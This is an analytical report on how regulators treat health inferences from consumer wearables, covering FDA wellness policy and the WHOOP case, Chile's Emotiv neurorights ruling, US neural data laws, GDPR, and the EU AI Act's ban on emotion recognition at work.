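The FDA accepts validation evidence such as "manufacturer testing" or peer-reviewed literature. In *General Wellness or Medical Device?* (2026), Sullivan, Shlesinger and colleagues object that the agency sets no minimum standard for the methods. A company could call its estimates validated after testing them on 30 healthy young volunteers or on 3,000 patients. The policy also does not require the company to publish the results. WHOOP's page about its blood pressure feature, *Blood Pressure Insights*, mentions validation against cuff readings but does not give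 the typical error.

The January guidance does not explain why the FDA now considers a wrong blood pressure reading low risk, when in July it had said that one could lead to a stroke. An example about exercise tracking mentions inaccuracy as a risk, but treats it as unimportant when the product makes no disease claim. The guidance still advises considering whether the FDA already regulates products of the same type, which had counted against WHOOP because the FDA regulates blood pressure monitors. Yet another of its examples, a wrist-worn tracker that outputs blood pressure, is classed as low risk if its values are validated. Sullivan and colleagues include internal inconsistencies among the four gaps they find in the policy.

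### How the case ended

The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, confirms that the agency dropped the matter. It attributes this to WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling, together with the updated guidance, and says that the FDA "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements against the modified feature. The decision applies only to that feature and is not a finding that it was never a medical device.

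The changes seem to have been small. WHOOP told MedTech Dive that it had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would think the app was classifying blood pressure clinically. In Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*, a spokesperson calls the changes "purely visual". By the company's account, a product that the FDA had called an unlawful medical device became an acceptable wellness product without any improvement in its estimates.

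Samsung (2026) brought blood pressure readings to its US watches on 31 March, before the closeout. Its announcement gave the number of American adults with high blood pressure and described the condition as a risk for heart disease and stroke. A week later, Samsung told Android Authority (2026) that the feature was not for medical use, followed the January guidance and needed no clearance. But the announcement fits awkwardly with that guidance, in which the FDA says a product is not a wellness product if its advertising refers to specific diseases.

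### The test applied to seizures, stress and mood

A seizure alarm fails the first part of the test because its purpose is to monitor a disease. *Non-electroencephalogram (EEG) physiological signal based seizure monitoring system*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers alarms that don't record brain activity, which are prescription devices. Clinical testing must measure the false alarm rate and "positive percent agreement", another name for sensitivity, and the labelling for patients and carers must include a detailed summary of the tests.

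The documents for EpiMonitor's FDA clearance in February 2024 report how accurately it detects seizures. Innolitics, which republishes clearance documents, lists results for a less sensitive setting meant for periods of light activity. In hospital recordings, that setting detected all 17 tonic-clonic seizures in patients over 21. In real-world data from an earlier Empatica wristband, it detected 80% of 3,625 seizures in the same age group, with 0.25 false alarms a day. Comparing the two results shows doctors and patients that the hospital figure was too optimistic.

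The rule sets no pass mark for either number, and the clearance summary gives none. The rule mainly requires the company to measure its errors and tell people about them, a requirement that does not apply to stress scores.

A product's class depends on its claims and not on the nature of its data, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key*. Empatica's wristband and Fitbit's stress feature both measure skin conductance, and the federal list of neurological devices in the eCFR has an entry for instruments that do this, so the sensors don't explain the difference in regulation.

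The policy's validation condition applies to a wristband that shows blood pressure because the value mimics a clinical one. It doesn't apply to a stress score from 0 to 100, because the company made up the scale and it has no clinical counterpart. The Garmin study's results would not affect the score's status under the policy. Yet the stress score needs evidence more, because wearers can check their blood pressure with a cuff but have no similar way to check the score.

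The FDA could not easily fix this by rewriting its guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) separates two groups of products. For the first, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules. The second is software that only encourages general health, with no link to disease, which the statute excludes from the definition of a device. A stress score marketed for relaxation most likely belongs in the second group.

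Mood is harder to classify because the FDA does not include it in its list of wellness areas, though stress management comes close. A feature that estimated the wearer's score on the PHQ-8, the depression questionnaire from the Fitbit study, would be showing a clinical value, and a warning at a score of 10 would use a clinical threshold. That would make the feature a medical device. If the same model reported "a low week" and named no disease, the company could plausibly sell it as a wellness feature. The argument the FDA made in July 2025 would have applied to this second version too, since its estimate would be just as closely tied to diagnosing depression.

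A relapse alarm for people with bipolar disorder needs evidence because it names a disease. A mood feature for the general public could go on sale with no published error rate, even though its alerts would be wrong more often. A compliant alert could suggest seeing a professional but could not identify what the watch had flagged, which leaves the wearer little to consent to.

The same question already arises for cognitive decline. Samsung's *A Care Companion for Family Health and Safety* (2026) describes a feature called Brain Health, designed "to help detect dementia early in older adults". It analyses lifestyle patterns from phones and wearables and alerts designated carers. A footnote to Samsung's announcement uses the phrase "general wellness and fitness purposes only" and disclaims any use in detecting disease. The FDA's wellness list includes mental acuity, but its examples concern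 improving skills such as concentration, and detecting dementia early is screening in any ordinary sense. Federal device classifications also include computerised cognitive assessment aids. As described, the feature would need FDA authorisation in the United States.

According to Android Authority's *Samsung says Galaxy wearables will soon help detect early signs of dementia* (2026), Samsung planned to launch the feature first as a beta in selected markets. In July 2026, Samsung (2026) announced a study with the University of California, San Francisco, that will follow people for a year to look for signs of cognitive decline in wearable data. So researchers were still looking for these signs six months after Samsung presented the feature.

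If Samsung renamed the output a "brain health trend" and dropped the word dementia, the feature might pass as wellness software. The alert to a relative would not necessarily disqualify it, since one of the FDA's examples of acceptable wellness software alerts a "healthcare provider, or family member" to unhealthy eating. The test does not depend on whether the person agreed to the alert. That omission matters a good deal when the feature infers that the person may be losing the capacity to agree.

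The table shows where each kind of feature would probably fall.

| Feature | Probable status | Evidence needed before sale | Error figures for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure alarm | Medical device | Clinical test of sensitivity and false alarms | Summary in the labelling |
| Blood pressure for wellness | Wellness | Validation by a method the maker chooses | None required |
| Stress score for wellness | Wellness | None | None required |
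| Mood score, no disease named | Probably wellness | None, unless it mimics a clinical scale | None required |
| Alert for depression or dementia | Medical device | FDA authorisation | Depends on the type of device |

### Lighter rules or more evidence

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who issued the January policy, defended it by comparing wearables to other sources of information. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Limits Regulations on Non-Medical Grade Wearable Fitness Devices* (2026), he says companies whose products only provide information should be free of FDA regulation, as long as they don't claim the products are medical grade. He does not want people changing their medicines because of an estimate. He would "let the market decide" on accuracy and let doctors choose which products to recommend.

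There is a reasonable case for this. Most wrong stress scores do little harm, and review takes time (149 days for EpiMonitor, even though its maker already had an earlier device cleared). In *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* (Craven, 2026), Gregory Curfman, executive editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, argues for reserving strict rules for cases where the public clearly needs protection. WHOOP's spokesperson made the industry's argument that low-risk technology helps people look after their own health.

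Buyers can only choose based on what they can see, though, such as the price, the battery life and how the band looks. A company that publishes no error rate doesn't lose sales to a more accurate rival, because buyers can't tell which device is more accurate. Blood pressure is the only feature in the table that a wellness buyer could check at home.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, makes the critics' case that people don't see these products as regulators do. He argues that dashboards and continuous health data make the products seem medically validated, and that many users reasonably assume they have been rigorously tested. Whyte compares them with dietary supplements, as Henry reports in *It’s time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*. A 1994 US law lets manufacturers say that a pill supports memory without meeting the standard of proof required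 for drugs. The label must carry a disclaimer, but studies suggest that buyers may still assume the claim has been checked.

There is little evidence of this for wearables in particular. The FDA wrote that some WHOOP members were monitoring their hypertension, but Karow notes that it did not say how many or how it knew. She also asks what harm is done if a worried person looks at the band and then goes for a proper test. The harm comes when the band gives a reassuring reading and the person doesn't go.

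Whyte proposes independent performance tests, labels that show buyers what kind of evidence supports a product, and standards of evidence that rise with a product's influence on health decisions. He would judge products by what they do in practice as well as by what their makers claim, and he accepts that the FDA may need new powers to do this. He does not want every wellness product to go through device review, because he thinks that could stifle innovation.

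The labels look like the best of these ideas for stress and mood features because they would keep the useful part of the seizure rule without the prescription or the wait. A label might state that, in a study of 730 students, the stress score rose about 3 points out of 100 between no stress and extreme stress. Few companies would disclose this voluntarily, so Congress would probably have to require it.

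## Consent to continuous inference: the Emotiv ruling in Chile and neural data laws

Better labels would tell buyers how often a wearable is wrong, but they would not settle what a buyer has agreed to once the device records all day, or what the company may later infer from the recordings. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled on part of this question in a case about a headset that records brain activity. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, described the ruling as the first of its kind.

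### Girardi's headset

Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator, ordered an Insight, a wireless EEG headband, from the website of Emotiv, a company in San Francisco. The headset arrived on 21 March 2022, and the judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) gives his account of what followed. He had to accept the company's terms to create an account in its cloud, and again to install the software that links the headset to a computer. His free licence did not let him export his recordings, and he decided not to pay for the "PRO" one. After recording, he learned that Emotiv had stored all his recorded brain data in its cloud.

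Girardi sued in April 2022, according to *Historic data protection ruling*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure. He wanted Emotiv to delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the Insight in Chile until it had done so. He listed risks such as hacking, re-identification and unauthorised reuse, but did not allege that any of these had happened. Girardi had himself proposed the constitutional clause at the centre of the case, Context reports.

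Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented to its use of his personal and brain data after a detailed explanation. It said it followed European data protection rules, which are stricter than Chile's, and that he could have withdrawn his consent at any time but never asked to. Girardi had complained that the company kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed their account. Emotiv answered that it had fully anonymised those data, so they were statistics and fell outside Chilean data protection law.

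The appeals court in Santiago sided with Emotiv in May 2023. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August.

### What the court decided

Since October 2021, Chile's constitution has required the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. The court found that Emotiv had violated this guarantee of physical and mental integrity, along with the right to privacy. Part of its reasoning had little to do with consent. Emotiv had sold the headset without a required customs certificate, and no health authority had assessed it. The court held that the authorities should examine a technology like this before anyone sells it in Chile.

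On consent, the court relied on Chile's law on research with human beings, which requires prior, express, free and informed consent. Researchers must ask again whenever the terms of the research change, unless an ethics committee considers the change minor. Emotiv therefore needed express consent to use the recordings for research before it could rely on its argument about anonymised statistics. The court also refused to treat a customer's acceptance of a product's terms as implied consent to research, so Emotiv needed a specific agreement that stated the purpose.

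The court ordered Emotiv to delete, without further formalities, everything stored in its cloud about Girardi's use of the headset. It did not order the company to change its privacy policy or stop selling the Insight, leaving those matters to the public health institute and the customs authority.

The deletion order is hard to reconcile with Emotiv's defence that it had anonymised its research copies. To delete Girardi's recordings from those copies, the company would have to identify them, which it could not do if they were anonymous. The judgment does not address this conflict. In the Chilean commentary *Protección de datos neuronales*, Garcés Ramírez notes that both the ruling's innovations and its omissions have drawn criticism and doubts.

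The follow-up to the ruling was modest. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* presents the health institute's 2024 report as the turning point. The report concluded that the Insight is not a medical device because Emotiv markets it for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA also bases this decision on intended use. In April 2026, a bill to implement the constitutional clause had passed the Senate and was before the Chamber of Deputies. Chile also passed a stronger general data protection law in 2024, which was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* reports that Emotiv's headsets remain on sale in other countries.

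Stanford Law School notes that some commentators think ordinary privacy law would have produced much the same result. That seems right for the deletion, but the constitutional clause may matter more for what software infers from the recordings. Besides recording EEG, the Insight gives users performance metrics, detects facial expressions and responds to "mental commands". The clause covers "information that comes from" brain activity, which could include a concentration score, but the court did not decide this. A stress score that a watch calculates from the pulse would be even harder to bring under the clause, because the watch never measures the brain.

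### Why one click is a poor fit

Girardi clicked to consent twice, both times before the headset had recorded anything. Consent given in advance works when people can predict what they are agreeing to, as with a cholesterol test, where they know what will be measured. Someone who agrees to continuous recording is also agreeing to whatever later software can extract from the recordings.

Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's neural data law, asked in Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) what a company that collects brain data today could "read from it five years from now." *BrainPhone* (2026) has already used recordings from consumer EEG headsets to infer speech and identity, which buyers of meditation headsets are unlikely to expect. The volunteers learned about these risks before they signed, and the experiment used only the digits 0 to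 9. Ordinary buyers get no such briefing, although consumer headsets already give outside apps access to the raw signal.

An update can also add new inferences without any new sensor. WHOOP's members must calibrate its blood pressure feature with an arm cuff, so nobody starts using it by accident. A mood score would need no such step, and a company could add one to millions of watches in one update. Existing inferences can change too. *Use of Consumer Wearables in Health Research* found that companies do not disclose their algorithms, which are often changeable. For example, a company that lowered the cutoff for a mania alert would be making a different inference under the same name.

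People can usually correct a bad first decision from experience. A runner whose watch miscounts laps notices and stops relying on it. But a person may not recognise their own hypomania, and someone who convulses in their sleep may not know it happened. In these cases wearers can't tell from experience whether the software is right, so a year of use doesn't make their consent much better informed.

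Withdrawing consent has limits as well. A company can delete a person's recordings if it knows whose they are. This includes pseudonymised recordings, where it keeps the names in a separate file, but not truly anonymised ones. Removing a person's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting a recording, because the model contains no entry for each person. Doing this reliably usually means retraining the model without their data, which few companies would do for one customer. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built on data it had illegally collected from children. That was a penalty for breaking the law, and an adult who simply changes their mind has no comparable power.

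Wearables also affect people who never consented to them. Klosowski (2026), in *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, argues that new devices increasingly affect the privacy of everyone near the owner, such as smart glasses that record whatever the owner looks at. A wristband's sensors record only the wearer, but its inferences can still involve others. If a woman's stress score rises every evening when her husband comes home, an app that also has her location could draw a conclusion about the marriage. The husband has not agreed to this, and the conclusion could easily be wrong because such scores track felt stress only weakly.

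Refusing consent is also hard. *The Quantified Body* (2025) calls informed consent hollow when policies are opaque and the product works only if people choose "agree" over "decline." Buyers have usually paid for the device before they are asked.

### What companies' terms allow

Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies*, rated the privacy policies of 17 manufacturers on 24 criteria, such as whether users can delete their data and whether the company limits how it uses that data. Each criterion was scored one point for low risk, two for some concerns and three for high risk, so totals could range from 24 to 72. Google had the best total, 33, and Xiaomi the worst, 60. WHOOP was in the highest-risk group. Agreement between raters was 89%.

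The average policy was 6,113 words long, which takes about 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. WHOOP's, the longest, was 12,125 words and takes about 50 minutes. The typical company revised its policy every nine to fifteen months, so reading every version would take perhaps half an hour a year for one device. Doherty and colleagues cite research that found up to 97% of users accept terms without fully understanding them. Length alone doesn't explain this. People also have dozens of other apps and accounts, and they can't change a policy by reading it.

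The percentages below come from Doherty and colleagues, and the counts follow from them.

| Criterion | Companies rated high risk, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Reporting on data requests from governments and others | 13 (76%) |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 11 (65%) |
| Telling users about a data breach | 10 (59%) |
| Privacy-protecting default settings | 7 (41%) |
| Easy deletion, with a clear policy | 4 (24%) |

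The policies did better on other criteria. Twelve companies were rated low-risk for letting users obtain their data, and nine for limiting use to stated purposes. The ratings assess only the policies, so a company with a well-written policy could score well whatever it does in practice. None of the 24 criteria covers what a company infers from the data or how often the inferences are wrong. A maker could add a depression score and keep the same rating if its policy mentioned the purpose.

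A newer review for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, covers fewer companies and a narrower set of questions. *Most Smart Watches, Rings, and Bands Lack Basic Transparency Reports* (Klosowski, 2026) examines how ten popular brands handle government demands and whether they offer end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company itself from reading the data. Klosowski read the companies' public policies, then emailed the companies to confirm the findings, but most did not reply.

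Only Apple and Google publish reports on how often they hand data to governments. They and WHOOP promise to notify users of police requests, and Oura joined them in June 2026. Only Apple offers end-to-end encryption, which is on by default for data in its Health app but does not cover other apps on the watch. EFF says that many wearable companies share data with third parties for marketing or to influence insurance rates, or use it to train AI models, but this review does not include a count.

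The terms for brain-recording headsets look worse. Genser, Damianos and Yuste examined 30 companies for the Neurorights Foundation in *Safeguarding Brain Data* (2024). According to a summary in *Neurotechnology Privacy* by TrustArc, which sells privacy services, 29 of the 30 reserved the right to transfer brain data to third parties, and only five committed to notifying users of a breach. TrustArc's heading, "96.7% share brain data", overstates the first figure, because a company that reserves a right may never use it, and a "third party" can be the firm that runs its servers. The foundation also campaigns for neural data laws, so it had a stake in the findings. Still, Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026) described much the same terms, with ambiguous policies and companies that reserve rights to secondary use.

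### What the laws protect

A law can protect the recording, such as an EEG trace, or the inference that software draws from it, such as "this person is depressed". Most American neural data laws protect the recording. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, illustrates the weakness of that approach by comparing two job applicants. Software labels both of them emotionally unstable, one from a wearable's neural signals and the other from old online posts. The label and the harm are the same, but a neural data law protects only the first applicant.

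Pulse and sweat readings raise the same difficulty. The peripheral nervous system, which links the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body, controls sweating and influences the heartbeat, so it is unclear whether a watch that measures skin conductance is measuring nervous activity or only its effects. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) describes four states' definitions of neural data, which all differ in scope.

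Colorado's law, in force since August 2024, covers measurements of the whole nervous system. But it classes neural data as a kind of "biological data", which it protects only when someone uses or intends to use them to identify a person. Hardly any consumer products use neural data this way, so Victory doubts that the law applies to many cases, if any.

California's definition, in force since January 2025, also covers the whole nervous system but excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". The stricter rules apply only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about someone. Arnold & Porter's *Neural data privacy regulation* (2025) explains that Colorado requires people to opt in, while California gives them only a limited right to opt out. Unlike Colorado's law, California's protects employees.

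Montana's law took effect in October 2025 and expressly excludes the "downstream physical effects" of nervous activity, such as breathing rate and pupil dilation. A stress score based on sweat or pulse would almost certainly fall outside it. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) calls the law the most extensive of the state laws because it requires express consent for collection, marketing, research and disclosure. However, it may apply to very few companies because legislators added it to a genetic privacy law and kept that law's definition of a regulated "entity", which covers consumer genetic testing companies and organisations that handle genetic data. Victory thinks this may have been an accident.

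Connecticut's law took effect in July 2026 and covers only data from the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), so it probably applies to headsets and not to watches. It does not explicitly exclude inferences, so a score that software calculates from an EEG recording may be more likely to be protected than one calculated from a pulse.

Vermont was one of two more states to act in 2026. In May, its governor signed the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026). The act recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy" but defines none of its terms, and an advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to propose definitions. The final act does not let individuals sue and provides no other way to enforce the rights it declares, although Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) had listed the bill in February among those that would let individuals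 sue.

Delaware went furthest. The Delaware Governor's Office's *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) announces a law that adds neural data to the sensitive categories and treats inferences as sensitive when companies use them to "reveal or identify" one of those categories. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that people will be able to see the inferences a company has drawn about them. Companies will need consent to process sensitive data, and the processing must be necessary for a disclosed purpose. A depression flag based on heart rate would probably count as sensitive because it reveals a health condition, but a stress score might not, because stress is not a diagnosis.

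The other states' general privacy laws make the same distinction. They protect information about health conditions, and Colorado's regulations extend this protection to inferences about a person's mental or physical health. Someone whose watch flags depression may therefore have rights that someone whose watch gives a stress score lacks, although both results could come from the same sensors.

Congress has not settled how to regulate neural data. Three senators announced the MIND Act, a bill on neural data, in September 2025, and Captain Compliance's *Emerging U.S. Regulation of Neural Data* (2026) described a Senate neural data bill as stuck in committee in January 2026. The SECURE Data Act, a broader privacy bill, could matter more. It was introduced in the House in April 2026 and referred to committee, where it remained in August, according to LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026). The IAPP,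 an association of privacy professionals, says in *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill* that the bill would override state privacy laws and would not let individuals sue. The privacy group EPIC warns in *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) that the bill would stop states from passing stronger protections as technology changes.

UNESCO's 2025 Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology has the widest scope but the least legal force, because it does not bind governments. As Horiuchi explains, it applies the same ethical principles to neural data and to non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states, and encourages governments to consider treating both as sensitive. It also addresses companies that require people to hand over such data in order to use a service.

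The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives special protection to data that reveal a person's physical or mental health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that sensitive data include data from which such facts can be deduced. European data protection authorities had advised in 2015 that a conclusion about someone's health counts as health data whether or not it is accurate. An incorrect depression flag therefore gets the same protection as a correct one. Companies generally need explicit consent to use such data, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The GDPR restricts scientific research less than the Chilean ruling does, because it treats research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, subject to safeguards.

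The table shows how each law treats an EEG recording and an inference about mood that software draws from pulse or sweat.

| Law | EEG recording | Mood inference from pulse or sweat | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Doubtful | In force, detailed bill pending in April |
| Colorado | Only if used to identify people | If it indicates a health condition | In force |
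| California | Yes, with a limited opt-out | Not as neural data | In force |
| Montana | Yes, but perhaps for few companies | Excluded | In force |
| Connecticut | Yes | Not as neural data | In force |
| Vermont | Right declared, terms undefined | Undefined | In force, report due in January |
| Delaware | Yes | If it reveals a health condition | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| UNESCO | Yes | Yes | Non-binding |
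| EU (GDPR) | If it reveals health | If it reveals health | In force |

Lawmakers have reasons for keeping inferences out of neural data laws. Typing involves the nervous system, as Victory points out, so a broad enough definition would classify every keystroke as sensitive data. Horiuchi adds that calling the output of inference software "mental data" could make weak science look like fact. Horiuchi proposes regulating any output that a company links to a person and presents as evidence of what they think or feel, without accepting that the output is true. That would cover a stress score but not keystrokes.

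### Remedies and what they would cost

The Chilean court's approach to research suggests asking for fresh consent each time a company wants to draw a new inference. This suits continuous recording much better than a single click. It could cause consent fatigue, because people who already accept 6,000 words unread will probably accept a weekly pop-up just as fast. Companies could easily make the prompts rarer by asking only when an inference concerns health or mental state, when a new recipient will see it, or when they change a threshold enough to alter who gets flagged.

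A useful consent prompt would fit on a phone screen and state what the software will infer, how often it is wrong for people like the wearer, and who gets the result. The feature would stay off until the wearer turned it on. Nobody seems to have tested whether wearers understand such prompts better than a privacy policy, though a company could do so cheaply before launch.

Processing the data on the device avoids some of these questions, because a company cannot reuse recordings that it never receives. Apple's Health app, a mass-market product, comes close by encrypting stored data by default and letting users keep it on the phone. EFF concedes that end-to-end encryption is technically harder, limits some features and makes certain AI features more difficult to build, so it asks companies only to offer encryption or local storage as an option. Some Garmin and Polar watches work without the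 cloud, though with fewer functions.

A seizure alarm has to send an alert, but the phone could send it without the raw recording. EpiMonitor sends both so that a clinician can look at the signals behind an alert. If the recordings stayed on the phone, the patient would lose this way to check for errors. Local processing also doesn't make an inference, such as a depression score, more accurate.

A right not to know has a longer history in medicine. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to know any information collected about their health and to have their wish not to know it respected. For a wearable, this would mean that someone could use the step counter without learning that the software has flagged possible early dementia. The case for this right is strongest where most alerts are wrong, as in depression screening of the general public,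 because people who declined the alerts would mostly be avoiding false alarms.

The wish not to know can conflict with other people's safety. A driver who has convulsions in their sleep may prefer not to find out, but their passengers would want them to know. If a wearer chooses not to know, the software should not draw the inference at all, because hiding the result from the wearer is the wrong way to honour that choice if the company or a relative can still see it. The device must ask everyone the same question, in the same words, during setup, because asking only after it has found something would reveal that there is something to know.

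Default deletion would remove old recordings unless the wearer chose to keep them. Girardi's case is a good argument for it. Emotiv said he could have asked for deletion but never did, and he got it by court order about 16 months after suing. Most people lack a former senator's resources and have little inclination to manage old data, so a right to deletion that depends on asking will often go unused.

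Deleting data would most hurt the people who benefit most from long records. A mood model may need months of a patient's own data, and a neurologist adjusting epilepsy drugs wants to see how many seizures a patient had last winter. Deleting the recording while keeping the inference would be worse than keeping both, because someone who disputes a seizure entry from two years ago would have nothing to check it against. A sensible default would delete the two together, after a period suited to the purpose, and let patients extend it. Models already trained on the data would remain unless the law also required retraining.

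All four remedies assume that the wearer is free to refuse. Horiuchi would add duties for whoever uses an inference, which grow with that party's power and the consequences for the person. Horiuchi would also add a presumption of prohibition for certain combinations, such as coercive inference about core attributes that feeds into a major decision. Horiuchi describes the scheme as a classification device without empirical validation, and a regulator would have to make many fine judgements to apply it. But it covers employees whose managers hand out the wristbands, a case that better consent forms cannot address.

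## Employers: the European ban on inferring emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems, including those in wristbands, that infer people's emotions at work or in education, even with their consent. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

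Marassi (2025) notes in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not contain the ban. The EU's data protection authorities wanted a much wider ban than the one adopted. In an opinion quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, they called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" in general, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. Lawmakers limited the ban to two settings where the person being watched has little power to object.

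### What counts as work, emotion and biometric data

The European Commission explained how it reads the article in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which it approved two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A workplace is any physical or virtual space where people do tasks for an employer or another organisation, such as a warehouse, a car or a video call. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. In education, it covers public and private institutions at every level, including their admissions tests. A student may choose to learn Spanish with an emotion-sensing app at home, but a school may not require the app.

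The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's examples include heartbeats, EEG and the way a person types. The ban therefore covers software that judges an employee's mood from their typing rhythm, but not software that judges it from the words in an email.

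Under the GDPR's narrower definition, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The Commission says that this condition does not apply to the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court adopted the GDPR's definition, many stress bands would fall outside the ban, because an hourly average of someone's skin conductance would hardly ever identify them.

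The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, anger, shame and excitement. The Commission reads the term broadly and says that calling an emotion an "attitude" does not avoid the ban. Stress is not among the Act's examples, but the Commission treats stress monitoring as covered. A seller could argue that its band measures a bodily reaction rather than a feeling, much as WHOOP's AI coach told a reviewer. The Commission's guidelines leave some room for that argument, because the Commission doesn't explain in them why stress should count as an emotion when fatigue does not.

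### Wearables under the guidelines

The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. Medical use means treatment with a device that carries the CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules. It does not include general wellbeing. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't monitor emotions to prevent theft or fraud. Even under an exception, the monitoring must be strictly necessary, and limited in time, scale and the people it covers. The employer must look for less intrusive alternatives and may not use the data for anything else.

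Suppose two people wear the same stress-sensing watch at work, one while answering phones and the other while handling dangerous chemicals. The employer may not monitor the phone worker's stress. It may monitor the chemical worker's if high stress would create a specific danger, but it may not use the readings to judge performance. In the EU, a project like Garmin's with offshore wind workers, which aimed partly to reduce risks and increase efficiency, would have to separate those aims. The safety exception would not cover increasing efficiency, but it might cover reducing risks if the company could show why stress during a particular task was dangerous.

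According to the Commission, a system that detects burnout or depression in staff remains banned. This is hard to reconcile with another of its examples, which says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. Depression is an illness, and the mood models in the Fitbit and Oura studies estimated questionnaire scores from sleep, movement and heart rate without identifying an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that the rules don't distinguish mood from emotion. An employer could base a defence on these ambiguities, but it would be risky because the Commission specifically names depression.

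The ban is much less likely to cover a seizure watch, because a seizure is not an emotion. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, so the Dutch project that put Garmin watches on students to develop a warning system for depression could continue. But a university that later used the finished system on its own students would probably break the ban.

The Commission's guidelines allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's own training, as long as the results never reach the human resources department and have no effect on the working relationship. By the same logic, an employer could perhaps give staff watches that show stress scores only to the wearer, though the guidelines do not cover that case. The guidelines prohibit software that tracks a team's emotional tone during video calls, so an employer could not avoid the ban by averaging individual stress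 scores into a departmental dashboard.

### Testing the line between fatigue and emotion

The Act does not count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, and it gives systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers as an example. A drowsiness band for lorry drivers is therefore outside the ban, and its buyer does not have to meet the conditions of the safety exception, such as strict necessity and a limit on reuse, although the GDPR still applies.

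Yet the same signals can be used for both permitted and banned inferences. *Wearable Technologies in Occupational Safety and Health* (Mendes, Terradillos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 studies, lists heart rate, heart rate variability, skin conductance and body temperature as signals that may help to detect fatigue, stress and physical overload. EEG can also be used for both kinds of inference. SmartCap, a headband that mining companies have used, estimates from EEG how close a driver is to falling asleep, while Emotiv's headset derives "performance metrics" from EEG. A company could record its drivers' pulse all day to detect fatigue and later run stress software on the same recordings. The second step would break the ban, but the drivers would have no way to notice.

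The Act bans inferring emotions at work partly because emotion recognition is unreliable, but that reason doesn't explain the exemption for fatigue very well. In the Garmin study, the watch's energy score was more closely linked to tiredness than its stress score was to felt stress, but the link was still much too weak to show who is fit to drive.

Two better reasons for the exemption are that a driver who falls asleep can kill people and that researchers can test a drowsiness detector against evidence other than the driver's own account. This evidence includes slower reactions, drifting out of a lane and signs of sleep in a full EEG recording. Researchers have no comparable evidence for testing a stress detector.

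Even a good drowsiness detector would make many mistakes. Suppose a band checks a driver every five minutes during an eight-hour shift, or 96 times, and the driver is drowsy at one check in a hundred. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the band would average 0.86 correct alerts and 0.95 false ones per shift, so slightly more than half of its alerts would be false. If the band only buzzes, a false alert does the driver little harm. If it also reports to a manager, a driver who works 220 shifts a year will collect about 200 false entries, which could look like evidence of late nights or drinking.

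Regulators would find it easier to check who receives an alert than which state the software inferred. A rule limiting drowsiness alerts to the driver, or to a dispatcher who deletes them at the end of the shift, would keep most of the safety benefit and remove much of the temptation to mine the data for other purposes.

### Why consent makes no difference

Article 5(1)(f) does not mention consent. The Act justifies the ban by the imbalance of power at work and in education. European data protection authorities had already said in 2017 that employees can almost never give, refuse or withdraw consent freely, because they depend on their employer. However, a footnote in the Commission's guidelines says that systems allowed under the medical and safety exceptions also require consent under data protection law. This brings back the problem of whether employees can consent freely, which the ban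 avoids.

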